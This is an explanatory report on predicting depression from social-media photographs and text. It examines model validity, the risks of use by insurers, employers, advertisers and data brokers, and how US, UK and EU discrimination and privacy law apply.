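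Ernala and colleagues looked at the words behind these errors. The first model treated "mental health", "illness" and "stigma" as signs of schizophrenia, but the patients rarely used them. It labelled one healthy person as ill after they joked about being "mentally ill" for using their phone in day mode. Another model missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies. Ernala and colleagues concluded that the models had learned the language of people who are open about schizophrenia or seek support, and these patients generally did neither on social media.

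The test has two serious weaknesses. It was very small, so although the measured AUC was 0.38, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.61. That range includes 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing, but not the 0.80 that the model achieved on Twitter users. The platform also changed along with the label. All the proxy data came from Twitter, while 99% of the posts from patients and volunteers came from Facebook, mostly from private accounts. Ernala and colleagues argued that the language of the two sites was similar enough to combine, but the change of site could still explain some of the drop.

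The fourth model may have had an unfair advantage too. Only 17% of the patients had supplied Twitter data, compared with 42% of the healthy volunteers, so a model that could tell a tweet from a Facebook post could have used that difference to help predict the diagnosis. The study is good evidence that proxy-trained models can fail on patients, but it cannot show how much of the failure comes from the labels. It also does not measure how such models would perform with depression or photographs.

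Similarly, in the systematic review *Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders*, most studies reported good to excellent accuracy without access to clinical diagnoses. Two studies that had clinical diagnoses reported the most modest results.

A partial remedy is to compare proxy labels with an established clinical measure, even if only for some of the participants, as *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) recommends. For a dataset like Shen's, researchers could invite a few hundred users from each group to a diagnostic interview and estimate how many of the labels were wrong. People who agreed to take part might not be typical, but even a rough estimate would help. Proxy labels remain common, and *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) lists them among the field's usual limitations, along with the lack of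 a proper control group.

### Moving from one dataset to another

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* that models also tend to lose much of their accuracy when researchers move them between datasets with similar labels, because they have learned the peculiarities of the first dataset. The paper discusses three depression datasets from Reddit, which differ in which forums they include, how many years of posts they cover and how researchers identified the depressed users.

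Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained text models on a collection of posts from several social-media sites to classify them as depression, anxiety, stress or normal. The AUC was about 0.98 on other posts from the same collection, but fell to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit comments and to about 0.60 on tweets, excluding one model that had already been trained on the Reddit data.

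This drop probably exaggerates the problem. The Reddit and Twitter posts had emotion labels, which Pall and Yadav converted into conditions, counting sadness as depression and anger as stress. A sad tweet doesn't mean its writer is depressed, so a model that classified it as normal might have been right. The new posts were also much shorter, averaging 14 to 19 words compared with 118. Training the models further on a few hundred posts from the new site raised the AUC by about 0.22 on average, which suggests that the models had learned the style and labels of one collection more than any general sign of illness.

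None of these transfer tests used images. Predictions from photographs may have similar problems, since people post different pictures on different sites.

### General vision-language models

The specialised systems in this section were trained on labelled users. A general vision-language model can answer questions about a set of photographs without this training. Bucur et al. and Marvi et al. used CLIP, which converts images into numbers but can't answer questions in text. Marvi et al. leave large vision-language models for future work.

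The scores in this section therefore don't show how accurately a current general model would identify depression from posted photographs, or how often it would refuse to answer. Testing one on the same datasets would not be conclusive, because a model that reads text well could score highly just by reading the screenshots and quotations, and some of these public posts may have been in its training data.

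A more informative test would use recent photographs from people who had completed a diagnostic interview and report results separately for pictures that contain text. It would also need to count each refusal to assess a depressed person as a missed case.

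## Who would use such predictions, and the harm and good they could do

Insurers, advertisers, employers and social-media companies all have reasons to want to know who is depressed. One woman said an insurer stopped her sick pay because of her Facebook photographs. Facebook has studied teenagers' moods for an advertiser, and data brokers have offered to sell the names of people with depression. These cases show how a model that predicts depression from photographs might be used, but no such software is known to have been involved in any of them, so the harm it could do is still largely a forecast.

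### An insurer and a holiday album

The clearest case of someone acting on photographs involved a person looking at them, not software. Nathalie Blanchard, an IBM employee in Quebec, was on long-term sick leave with major depression when the insurer Manulife stopped her payments in autumn 2009. According to AP's *Canadian woman loses benefits over Facebook photo* (2009), she said the company told her she was available to work because of Facebook. The pictures showed her at a Chippendales bar, at a birthday party and on holiday, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Insurance agent saw photos of employee at a bar and on vacation*. Blanchard said her doctor had advised her to try to have fun. Her lawyer asked for a new psychiatric evaluation, and Time reported that a Quebec court would hear the case that December. This account is Blanchard's side of the dispute, and Manulife may have had other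 grounds for stopping the payments.

*The Benefits of Facebook, or Lack Thereof, When Depressed* (2009), a post on the legal blog Slaw, explains why photographs are poor evidence in such a case. A photograph can show someone with a supposed back injury bending and lifting, but depression doesn't limit strength or flexibility in that way. Depression also lasts for weeks, whereas a photograph records one moment that the person chose to share. Even the students with severe symptoms in the Brazilian Instagram study used cheerful hashtags.

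Software could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose an insurer ran the 2017 All-data model on 100 claimants who were depressed, and the model's 70% sensitivity for single days also held for people. It would label 30 of them "not depressed", and they could lose their income. Missed cases cause the harm here, but an insurer deciding whom to accept as a customer would do more harm through false alarms.

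### Teenagers' moods and advertising

The Australian's *Facebook targets ‘insecure’ young people* (May 2017) described a confidential 23-page document that Facebook staff had prepared for one of Australia's four largest banks. The document covered 6.4 million school pupils, students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand. According to the newspaper, Facebook could work out when young people felt "stressed", "useless" or a "failure" by monitoring their posts, pictures, interactions and internet activity.

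That list includes pictures, but the article's only example of image recognition concerns how people depict moments such as meal times. HuffPost went further, reporting that the software could glean "uncomfortable insights" from users' photographs. The published details don't show that Facebook detected low mood from the photographs themselves.

Facebook apologised to the newspaper and opened an investigation. But in its public reply, *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, the company denied offering tools to target people by emotional state, and wrote that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data and was never used to target advertisements. It admitted that the research had not gone through its normal review.

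Even if that reply is accurate, advertisers may need only group data to exploit teenagers' moods. The document described Monday to Thursday as a time for "building confidence" and the weekend as a time for "broadcasting achievements". An advertiser could time a campaign to match these patterns without knowing how any particular teenager felt.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of public policy at Facebook until 2017, made a stronger allegation at a US Senate hearing (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). She testified that the company identified 13- to 17-year-olds who felt worthless or helpless and passed this information to advertisers. She also said that if a girl deleted a selfie, the company treated it as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Software can log such a deletion without analysing the picture.

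Sarah Wynn-Williams listed more of the data she says the company used to infer emotions in her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025). It included photographs people had uploaded or engaged with, posts they had written or deleted, comments, private conversations and information from data brokers. She did not explain what the company learned from the photographs. She also cited a patent application for determining personality traits, including emotional stability, but an application shows only that a company considered a method.

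Meta, formerly Facebook, described her memoir as a mix of old claims and "false accusations about our executives", and kept pointing to its 2017 denial. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Grassley (2025) argued that internal messages made that denial appear misleading. In one exchange, the policy executive Joel Kaplan asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it didn't target people based on insecurity or feelings. The deputy chief privacy officer replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." So at least one senior employee thought the company could not honestly issue a blanket denial. The exchange doesn't show how often such targeting happened or whether photographs were involved.

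### Looking for people at risk of suicide

Facebook's best-documented use of inferred mental states is its search for users at risk of suicide. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) describes the system in use at the time, in which one set of programs scored the words of a post and its comments. A random forest, the type of model that Reece and Danforth used, combined these scores with details such as the time and day of the post. Comments such as "Tell me where you are" tended to appear under the most urgent posts, and "Call anytime" under less urgent ones.

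Early versions raised too many false alarms, because people often write things like "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". The engineers improved the system by training it on posts that users had reported and staff had judged harmless. Staff reviewed each post the software flagged and offered the user support. In serious cases, they could contact local authorities. In roughly its first year, the system's alerts led to more than 1,000 wellness checks, in which first responders visit someone who may be in danger.

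Card does not mention photographs. Facebook's launch announcement, *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017), also covers live video and lists viewers' comments among the signals. The system looks for expressions of suicidal thoughts, which are a much more direct signal than the colour of people's pictures. One of its engineers told Card, "we're not trying to make a mental health diagnosis".

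The programme has grown since then. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), the company made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025 after learning of posts that suggested a credible risk. Meta now also alerts supervising parents when a teenager's conversation with its chatbot suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. A person checks each conversation first, but Meta sends the alert even if the teenager's meaning is ambiguous, and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary.

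OECD's *Meta AI Suicide Alert Enables Police to Prevent Suicide in Meerut* (2026) describes how Indian police reached a 25-year-old man within eight minutes of an Instagram alert. But a single rescue can't show how often alerts help, and Meta's 19,000 is a count of referrals, some of which may have sent police to people in no danger. Scientific American reported a researcher's view that there is little evidence that resources such as suicide hotlines save lives. She had also found that people sometimes block friends who report their posts, which makes those friends less willing to report again.

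### Buying a diagnosis instead of inferring one

Anyone who wants a list of people with depression may be able to buy one. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans’ Mental Health Data*, Kim (2023) contacted 37 data brokers, identified herself as a researcher, and asked for data on people with conditions such as depression and on people taking antidepressants. Eleven were willing to sell. One advertised the names and postal addresses of people with depression, bipolar disorder and other conditions. Another charged 20 cents a record for 10,000 aggregated records, and less for larger orders. The ten brokers who had the most contact with her all asked why she wanted the data, but there was little sign that they checked her answer.

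Some brokers also guess at people's health. The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) examined files that the broker Acxiom released to consumers under new state privacy laws. The files contained predictions in more than 3,000 categories, including alcohol use, body mass index and the chance of having a mammogram. Acxiom's customers included large insurers and banks, though this doesn't show that an insurer used a health prediction to set a price or refuse cover. One woman said much of the information in her 58-page file was wrong.

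Location data can also reveal an illness. Scaturro and Zenda (2026), in *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too*, describe a man who kept seeing advertisements for fake cancer cures on his phone when he visited his oncologist. The American medical privacy law does not cover phone location data. The Texas company Datamasters resold contact details for millions of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and other conditions, according to Citrus Heights Messenger's *Marketing firm fined for selling health data* (2026). California's regulator fined the company $45,000 for failing to register as a data broker.

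As far as anyone has described them, these records did not come from photographs. Photographs would probably add little for now, since even a broker's list with half its entries wrong would be about ten times as precise as the 2017 All-data model's labels in the general population. An advertiser or employer would have more reason to use photographs if the models improved or if the law cut off the supply of lists.

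Employers already have access to depression software that uses a camera. *Big Bad Feelings* (Nagy, 2024) describes Aiberry, a company whose technology grew out of academic research on tiny facial movements and later added voice and language. Aiberry supplies assessments to employees through workplace wellness programmes and gives employers figures on the return on their investment. Employees take these assessments knowingly, whereas an employer or insurer could search public photographs without telling anyone. Because such searches could be secret, not finding one in these cases is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

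### Weak models, accurate models and exclusion

Suppose 40 of 1,000 job applicants are depressed, and an employer rejects everyone whom a model labels depressed. The table compares the 2017 All-data model, a model as accurate as the PHQ-9 questionnaire, and an imaginary, nearly perfect model. It applies each model's sensitivity and specificity to people, although the 2017 figures are for single days.

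| Model | Sensitivity and specificity | Depressed applicants rejected | Other applicants rejected | Share of those rejected who are depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 All-data model | 70% and 48% | 28 | 501 | 5% |
| As accurate as the PHQ-9 | 85% and 85% | 34 | 144 | 19% |
| Nearly perfect | 99% and 99% | 40 | 10 | 80% |

A weak model can do harm if people trust its labels. An employer who had read that the 2017 model was better than a doctor might rely on it and so turn away 501 people for an illness they didn't have. The rejected applicants would probably never learn why, so few could object.

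Greater accuracy protects most of these people but harms those who are depressed. The nearly perfect model excludes all 40 of them, and four in five of its labels reveal a real illness. A person labelled by the weak model can truthfully say that its labels are usually wrong. An accurate model takes away that defence, and more employers and insurers would want to buy it.

A label can also do harm when no employer or insurer acts on it. Someone wrongly labelled as depressed may worry and go through an unnecessary assessment, and a depressed person whose illness the model misses may put off seeing a doctor. A correct label can reveal an illness to people from whom the person had kept it private. Nagy gives the example of a person who feels safe mentioning their low mood in a favourite forum or to a few close friends on Instagram. A program that collects the post takes it beyond the audience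 they chose, and a company may receive the result before the person has considered that they might be ill.

### Selling to people who feel low

A mental-health label is useful to a seller if low mood makes people easier to persuade. Wynn-Williams testified that advertisers believe it does. After the 2017 leak, the charity Money and Mental Health similarly warned that "when we're down, our defences are down too". Its research found that people who buy things to cheer themselves up may briefly feel better, then blame themselves and feel worse.

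Advertisers can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in medicine, because showing an advertisement to the wrong person costs them very little. But the 2017 All-data model would be of little use to them, because the people it labels depressed are barely more likely than average to be depressed. The Pre-diagnosis model's labels are slightly more informative, so they might be worth paying for if depressed people were much more likely to buy the product.

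### Changing what people post

People who know that software is scanning for signs of illness may stop being open about it. In MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), a critic warned that users who feared a visit from the police might avoid honest conversations about suicide. He wanted independent checks for such unintended effects. Facebook's representative replied that publishing too many details could let people "play games with the system". Both concerns are reasonable, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the system works.

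Such predictions would give people reasons to change what they post. A job applicant would have a reason to post bright pictures full of friends, while someone claiming sick pay for depression would have a reason to hide them. Nagy imagines a tool that covers the signs of depression with "cheerful artificial noise", but doubts that such individual tricks would achieve much and worries that they could distract from collective opposition. If many people changed their pictures, the models would become less accurate, and people who didn't know about the monitoring would be the easiest to label.

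### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

A model that relies on colour could mislabel women more often than men. Among the larger group of Twitter users studied by Guntuku and colleagues, being a woman had a correlation of 0.16 with posting greyscale images. If there were equal numbers of men and women, and greyness followed a bell curve with the same spread in both, the gap between their averages in standard deviations would be:

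2 × 0.16 / √(1 − 0.16²) = 0.32

A program that used only greyness, with a cut-off that labelled 20% of men depressed, would label about 30% of women depressed. If depression were equally common in men and women, all the extra labels would be mistakes. Younger people, who also posted greyer images, would face the same problem. Real models combine many features, which could make the gap smaller or larger.

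Race could have a similar effect, since a model with access to profile pictures could raise or lower someone's score based on their apparent race.

A model trained in one country may also fail in another. Saturation was related to depression in opposite ways in the American and Brazilian Instagram studies. The studies differed in much more than culture, but a model that had learned the American pattern would have counted saturation in the wrong direction for the Brazilian students.

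Bias can enter through the labels as well. Nagy cites historical research that men tended to be diagnosed with alcohol use disorder and women with depression, and that Black men were diagnosed with schizophrenia while white boys were diagnosed with autism. A model trained on such diagnoses would learn who tends to get each label, as well as anything it learned about illness. Testing it against more such diagnoses would not expose the problem. Researchers would need to use structured interviews and publish sensitivity and specificity for each group.

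### The case for use

The strongest reason to try new methods is that much depression goes unrecognised, partly because many people never raise the subject with a doctor. Kim notes that cost and stigma keep people with mental illness from getting care. A program that detected a change in someone's posts and suggested a check-up could reach some of these people earlier and privately.

A diagnosis can also be welcome. Nagy, who has been diagnosed with depression, points out that a diagnosis can give people access to treatment and to adjustments at work or school. It can also help them understand themselves and find others with similar experiences. Someone who wants these things may welcome an early warning, even one that is often wrong, as long as they asked for it and nobody else sees it.

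But if people agree to take part, asking them about their symptoms is usually simpler. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for screening and 40 of them are depressed. The next table compares giving everyone the PHQ-9 with giving it only to those the 2017 All-data model flags. It assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the questionnaire's.

| | PHQ-9 for everyone | All-data model, then PHQ-9 |
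|---|---|---|
| People who fill in the questionnaire | 1,000 | 529 |
| Depressed people found | 34 | 24 |
| False alarms | 144 | 75 |

Starting with photographs would spare 471 people nine short questions and roughly halve the false alarms, but it would miss ten more depressed people. A medical practice could instead reduce false alarms by raising the questionnaire's cut-off, without collecting pictures.

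Photographs would have a clearer advantage in monitoring people over time. Someone who had recovered from depression could let a program check their new pictures and warn them of a possible relapse when they might not think to fill in a questionnaire. Nobody yet knows whether this would work. *MoodCapture* measured symptoms repeatedly, so it is closer than the 2017 study to what such a service would need, but its model was only slightly better than guessing.

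### What people will accept

According to Scaturro and Zenda, more than 92% of patients in a 2022 American Medical Association survey said their health data should not be available for purchase. This result doesn't show how people feel about screening they have requested, or whether they consider a guess based on their photographs to be health data.

Many people refused to share their Instagram data with researchers in the 2017 study, but nearly everyone in *MoodCapture* let an app photograph their face. These participants are not typical, because they had already joined a long study of their own illness, but their willingness suggests that purpose and trust matter at least as much as how intimate the pictures are.

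One person's consent doesn't cover the friends and relatives who appear in their photographs, or the followers whose comments some models in this field use. An employee may also feel unable to refuse an assessment that their company describes as voluntary.

Researchers who build these models have raised similar concerns. *A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States from Social Media* (Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) sorts the problems into three areas: gaps in ethical oversight, doubts about the validity of the data and methods, and the consequences for the people affected. These areas overlap in practice. For instance, Facebook's Australian research did not go through the company's own review, so it reached a bank before anyone had properly considered how it might affect teenagers.

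### Objections from disability studies

Some critics would object to automated diagnosis even if it were accurate. Nagy, who writes from the perspective of disability studies, asks whom a diagnosis is for. Patients usually seek a diagnosis themselves and choose what to tell the clinician. A program that monitors a whole population instead diagnoses people who haven't asked, and typically gives the result to a company, employer or government. Nagy calls this "neuropaternalism" because it singles people out for correction, even when the intentions are good. Apple and the University of California, Los Angeles, have worked on using phone and watch data to detect depression and prompt people to seek care. Nagy wonders what would happen to an employee who received such a prompt and declined the care their employer thought suitable.

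He also argues that these programs treat sociability on a platform as a sign of health. For example, researchers may measure social withdrawal by how many followers someone has or how often they reply to mentions. Counting faces in photographs raises the same concern, because the software could classify someone who is lonely, or who simply prefers landscapes, as depressed.

Nagy also objects that a clinician can listen, wait and decide not to diagnose, whereas a program must always classify. This is less convincing, because designers can let a program return "uncertain", or show its result only to the person concerned. Nagy also worries that one system could classify someone as depressed and another classify the same person as healthy. Doctors disagree too, but a patient can ask a doctor for reasons or see a different one, which someone labelled by a hidden program cannot do.

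## What the law says when mental illness is a protected characteristic

Disability is a protected characteristic in American, British and European law, so employers may not discriminate against someone because of it, and depression often counts as a disability. Discrimination law mainly limits what employers do with a prediction of depression. It doesn't necessarily forbid a company to make the prediction, and it is little help to people who never learn that one was made. Data protection law covers whether a company may infer depression from photographs and whether the person can find out. The EU's AI Act also bans a few kinds of system.

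### When depression counts as a disability

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects people with an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, such as sleeping, concentrating or interacting with others. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act at work, states in *Depression, PTSD, & Other Mental Health Conditions in the Workplace* that major depression "should easily qualify". A condition need not be permanent or severe to qualify. If the symptoms come and go, the test is how limiting they are when present.

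The UK's *Equality Act 2010* is stricter. The impairment must make ordinary daily activities substantially harder, and that effect must be long-term. Under the schedule reproduced in LexisNexis' *Part 1 Determination of Disability* (2010), an effect is long-term if it has lasted at least 12 months, or is likely to last that long or for the rest of the person's life. A treated episode of depression typically lasts three to six months, so a first episode may not qualify. But the law treats an effect that has stopped as continuing if it is likely to recur. Someone in their third episode in six years therefore has a much stronger claim than someone with identical symptoms in their first.

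Neither law makes employers hire people who can't do the job. But according to the EEOC's guide, an employer who rejects someone because of a condition needs objective evidence that the person can't perform the duties, or would create a significant safety risk, even with a reasonable accommodation (a change to how the job is done, such as a quieter office). A depression score doesn't provide that evidence, because even a perfectly accurate one would show only that an applicant has depression, and many people with depression do their jobs well.

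The ADA also forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. This rule would still apply if a seller renamed its depression score "resilience". If the 2017 All-data model's figures for single days held for people, 30% of depressed applicants would get past it, compared with 48% of the others:

0.303 / 0.478 = 0.63

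A depressed applicant would be about two thirds as likely to pass as one without depression, and the employer would have to justify using the score.

The Equality Act gives insurers more freedom. They can treat disabled customers differently if doing so is reasonable and they use information that is relevant to the risk and from a source on which it is reasonable to rely. The 2017 models are probably too inaccurate to meet that condition, though a much more accurate model might.

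### People wrongly believed to be depressed

If the 2017 models were applied to the general population, roughly nine in ten or more of the people they labelled depressed would not have depression. Legal protection for these people depends on whether the law covers someone who is wrongly believed to have a mental illness.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers anyone whom an employer treats badly because of an impairment the person has or is thought to have, even if the impairment doesn't limit them. The main exception is for impairments that are both minor and transitory, meaning that they last six months or less. An employer might argue that a spell of low mood fits this exception, but could hardly argue that major depression does. The Employer Handbook's *A False Cancer Diagnosis Could Not Cure the Employer's Very Real ADA Problem* describes an employee whose cancer diagnosis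 turned out to be wrong. He had to prove only that his employer believed he had a condition that was neither minor nor transitory. The same reasoning should apply when a model wrongly identifies someone as depressed.

British law also protects people mistakenly believed to be disabled, but less generously. Lisa Coffey, a police constable in Wiltshire, had slight hearing loss that did not affect her work. When she applied to transfer to the Norfolk force, a medical examination put her hearing just outside the recruitment standard, and the medical adviser recommended a practical test. Norfolk refused the transfer without giving her the test. The officer who made the decision worried that her hearing would deteriorate and leave her on restricted duties.

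In *Chief Constable of Norfolk v Coffey* (2019), the Court of Appeal held that treating Coffey less favourably because of a perceived disability was direct discrimination, although Coffey was not disabled. Lewis Silkin's *Discrimination because of a perceived disability is unlawful confirms Court of Appeal* (2019) explains that the decision-maker doesn't need to know the legal definition of disability, but must believe that the person has a condition with all the features in that definition.

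This is a difficult test for someone with a depression label to meet. In *Discrimination because of perceived disability*, Bryan advises claimants to bring evidence of what the decision-maker thought about each part of the definition. A manager who sees "depressed: 0.71" on a screen may have no opinion about whether the illness has lasted a year or will come back. The claim could succeed if the manager thought the applicant would always be off sick, but it would probably fail if the manager thought the applicant was going through a bad patch. An American court would not need to know how limiting the employer thought the illness was.

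Norfolk also argued that it had rejected Coffey for failing to meet a standard, not for a perceived disability. The court disagreed because a stereotyped assumption about hearing loss had significantly influenced the decision. But Bryan notes that most cases about whether someone can do the work belong under a different section of the Act, which covers unfavourable treatment because of something arising from a disability. The court left open whether that section protects people who are only perceived to be disabled. An employer that says it rejected an applicant for expected absences rather than depression might benefit from that uncertainty.

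### A prediction that someone will become depressed

A seller could present its score as a forecast of illness. A positive label from the 2017 Pre-diagnosis model, for example, could mean that someone is already ill but has not seen a doctor, or that they will become ill later. In the United States, a rejected applicant's case could depend on which of these the employer believed.

Ronald Shell had worked for 33 years at a Chicago railyard when BNSF took over its operations and he had to reapply. BNSF refused to hire him because it feared that his weight would lead to sleep apnoea, diabetes or heart disease, and that he would suddenly collapse near heavy machinery. It did not think he was already ill. In *Ronald Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe* (2019), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled for the company. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects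 someone regarded as "having" an impairment, and the judges held that this means having it now.

A month earlier, the Eleventh Circuit had reached the same conclusion in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. STME, LLC* (2019). A Florida massage business had fired a therapist, Kimberly Lowe, because she planned to visit her sister in Ghana and the owner feared she would bring back Ebola, although Ghana had no outbreak. The court held that the law did not cover an employer's belief that a healthy worker might become ill later. Judge Adalberto Jordan agreed with the result but wrote that, if the allegations were true, the owner had engaged in the kind of stereotyping the ADA was meant to prevent.

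The EEOC argued for the opposite reading in both cases. In an example in its compliance manual, an employer withdraws a job offer after learning that the applicant's genes increase their risk of colon cancer, and the EEOC considers the applicant protected. The Seventh Circuit replied that other EEOC guidance excludes a predisposition to illness from the definition of an impairment. The judges' reading fits the statute's wording better, but it leaves healthy people unprotected when an employer acts on a model's prediction that they may become ill.

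The Eighth Circuit's more recent decision in *David Meza v. Union Pacific Railroad Co* (2025) narrows the gap. Meza had a brain haemorrhage after a motorcycle accident. His neurologist cleared him to return to work, but the railway's medical examiner feared unpredictable seizures and recommended restrictions that kept him out of his job for five years. The railway argued that it was worried only about future seizures. The court held that a jury could find otherwise, because the examiner's report described an injury and a chemical alteration in Meza's brain, which could amount to a present impairment even without seizures. It compared his condition to epilepsy, which is a disability even between seizures. The judges sent the case back to the lower court, which could still rule for the railway on other grounds, such as safety.

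A depression forecast could resemble either kind of case. An employer who thinks an applicant is well but likely to become depressed is in the same position as BNSF. One who thinks the photographs reveal an illness that isn't yet apparent is closer to Union Pacific. People with recurrent depression are better protected, because the ADA covers impairments that are episodic or in remission, as well as anyone with a record of a disability. But for someone who has never been ill, rejection based on the same score could be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the seller says it predicts future depression or detects an existing illness.

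The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars employers from using genetic information or family medical history in hiring. The employer in the colon cancer example would now be breaking that law, even if the ADA didn't cover the case. No equivalent federal law covers predictions from photographs.

UK law has a similar gap. The Equality Act protects someone with a progressive condition once it has even a minor effect on their daily activities, if that effect is likely to become substantial. Coffey won because the officer believed she had such a condition. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Law Cases* quotes the appeal tribunal's warning of "a gap in the protection" if employers could dismiss someone in advance because they wrongly expected an impairment to get worse. But Lewis Silkin points out that someone whose condition has not yet had any effect appears to be unprotected if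 the employer knows this. An applicant who is well now but whom a model predicts will become depressed has an even weaker case, because they may have no condition at all.

### Whether a photograph-based score is a medical examination

The ADA also limits what employers may try to learn. The EEOC's guide lists four situations in which they may ask medical questions:

- when someone requests a reasonable accommodation
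- after a job offer but before work starts, if everyone entering the same kind of job gets the same questions
- for affirmative action, where answering is voluntary
- during employment, if there is objective evidence that the person may be unable to do the job or may pose a safety risk

An employer who screens applicants' photographs before making an offer fits none of these. Its best defence is that it hasn't questioned or examined anyone. No clinician is involved, nobody touches the applicant, and a recruiter may lawfully look at a public Instagram page.

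The EEOC's older enforcement guidance defines a medical examination as a procedure or test that seeks information about someone's physical or mental impairments or health. It lists several factors, including whether a health professional gives the test, whether it takes place in a medical setting, and whether its purpose is to reveal an impairment. A photograph-based score doesn't meet most of these factors, but it clearly meets the last, and under the guidance one factor can be enough.

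The closest precedent is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), in which a company gave employees seeking promotion a long personality questionnaire. The Seventh Circuit classed it as a medical examination because its designers had partly intended it to reveal mental illness, even though the company said it was measuring job-related traits and no psychologist interpreted the answers. A product sold to detect depression from photographs would more clearly count as a medical examination, although applicants would not take a test. The EEOC also treats questions to third parties about someone's disability as medical inquiries. A court therefore seems likely to forbid an employer to buy an applicant's depression score before making a job offer, but no published ruling appears to have decided the question.

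An employer has more freedom after making a job offer, and could in principle score every new recruit for the same job if it kept the results confidential. But it could not withdraw an offer because of depression unless the reason was job-related and consistent with business necessity. Voluntary health programmes may also include medical examinations, so an employer could lawfully offer staff an assessment by camera as part of one.

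In Great Britain, an employer must not ask about an applicant's health before offering work, with some exceptions. The Equality Act doesn't specify who has to be asked for this ban to apply, so ordering a report from a company could count as asking. Only the Equality and Human Rights Commission can take action over the question itself. But if an employer asks and then rejects the applicant, a tribunal can require the employer to prove that it did not discriminate.

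### Health data in Europe

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the inference itself. It forbids companies from processing special category data, which includes data about a person's physical or mental health, unless one of ten exceptions applies. A score labelled "depression" and attached to a named person is clearly health data, but a folder of holiday photographs doesn't become health data just because a program could infer something about health from it.

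The EU's Court of Justice has rejected arguments similar to one a seller might make, that its score is only a guess from ordinary pictures. In 2022 it held that Article 9 covered publishing the name of an official's partner, because the name could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company meant to obtain it. In 2024 it treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data, although the customers might have been buying for someone else. Article 9 therefore covers false positives too, which makes it broader than the British test for perceived disability.

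One exception is for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The applicant has published the photographs, but not a diagnosis. The court ruled in 2024 that when the privacy campaigner Max Schrems mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, he did not give Facebook permission to use other data about it for advertising. If even an open statement has such a limited effect, posting a dark photograph can hardly count as making one's depression public. A company could instead ask for explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and a job applicant who fears rejection would find it hard to refuse.

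The GDPR also helps people find out what data companies hold about them. A company that gets someone's personal data from another source must usually tell them within a month, and anyone can ask for a copy of their data. Article 22 restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a client relies heavily on it. The same reasoning would apply to a company that sells depression scores to employers. The UK kept most of these rules when it left the EU, but the EU court's rulings since 2021 do not bind British judges.

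These rules may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited the strictest protection to data that directly reveal sensitive facts, excluding most inferences from photographs. Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that the Commission dropped this limit from its final proposal, to the relief of the chair of Europe's data protection board.

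The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. An earlier draft also appeared to drop the Commission's changes to Article 22, and campaigners welcomed this in EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The European Parliament should settle its own position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection", 2026). Negotiations will follow, so the old text of the GDPR still applies in December 2026.

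Rudl reports that, under the package, the member states would let companies with a legitimate interest train AI on personal data without consent, though people could object. The Commission also proposed an exception for special category data that remain in an AI system by accident. According to a Council of the EU paper, the exception would apply only if the company does not aim to process them. A company that sells depression scores does aim to process such data, so the exception wouldn't cover it. The developer of a general vision-language model might qualify, even if a customer could later ask the model whether a photographer seems depressed.

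### American privacy law

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 9. The federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle data for them. It usually doesn't cover a social-media platform or data broker that infers depression from someone's pictures. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers about health data, as it did in 2023 when it accused the online therapy service BetterHelp of sharing users' information with advertisers. But the agency has to show that a company's conduct was unfair or deceptive, which is harder if the company never promised privacy.

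Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in 2024, covers information about a person's "past, present, or future" physical or mental health. It explicitly includes inferences an algorithm draws from data unrelated to health. Companies need consent to collect more of this information than a requested service requires, and a signed authorisation to sell it. The word "future" extends the act to forecasts of depression, which the appeals courts have excluded from the ADA.

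However, the Washington law has two weaknesses for job applicants. It does not protect people acting in an employment context, and an employer would argue that applicants are doing that. It also excludes publicly available information, which may include a public photograph but much less clearly includes a score calculated from one.

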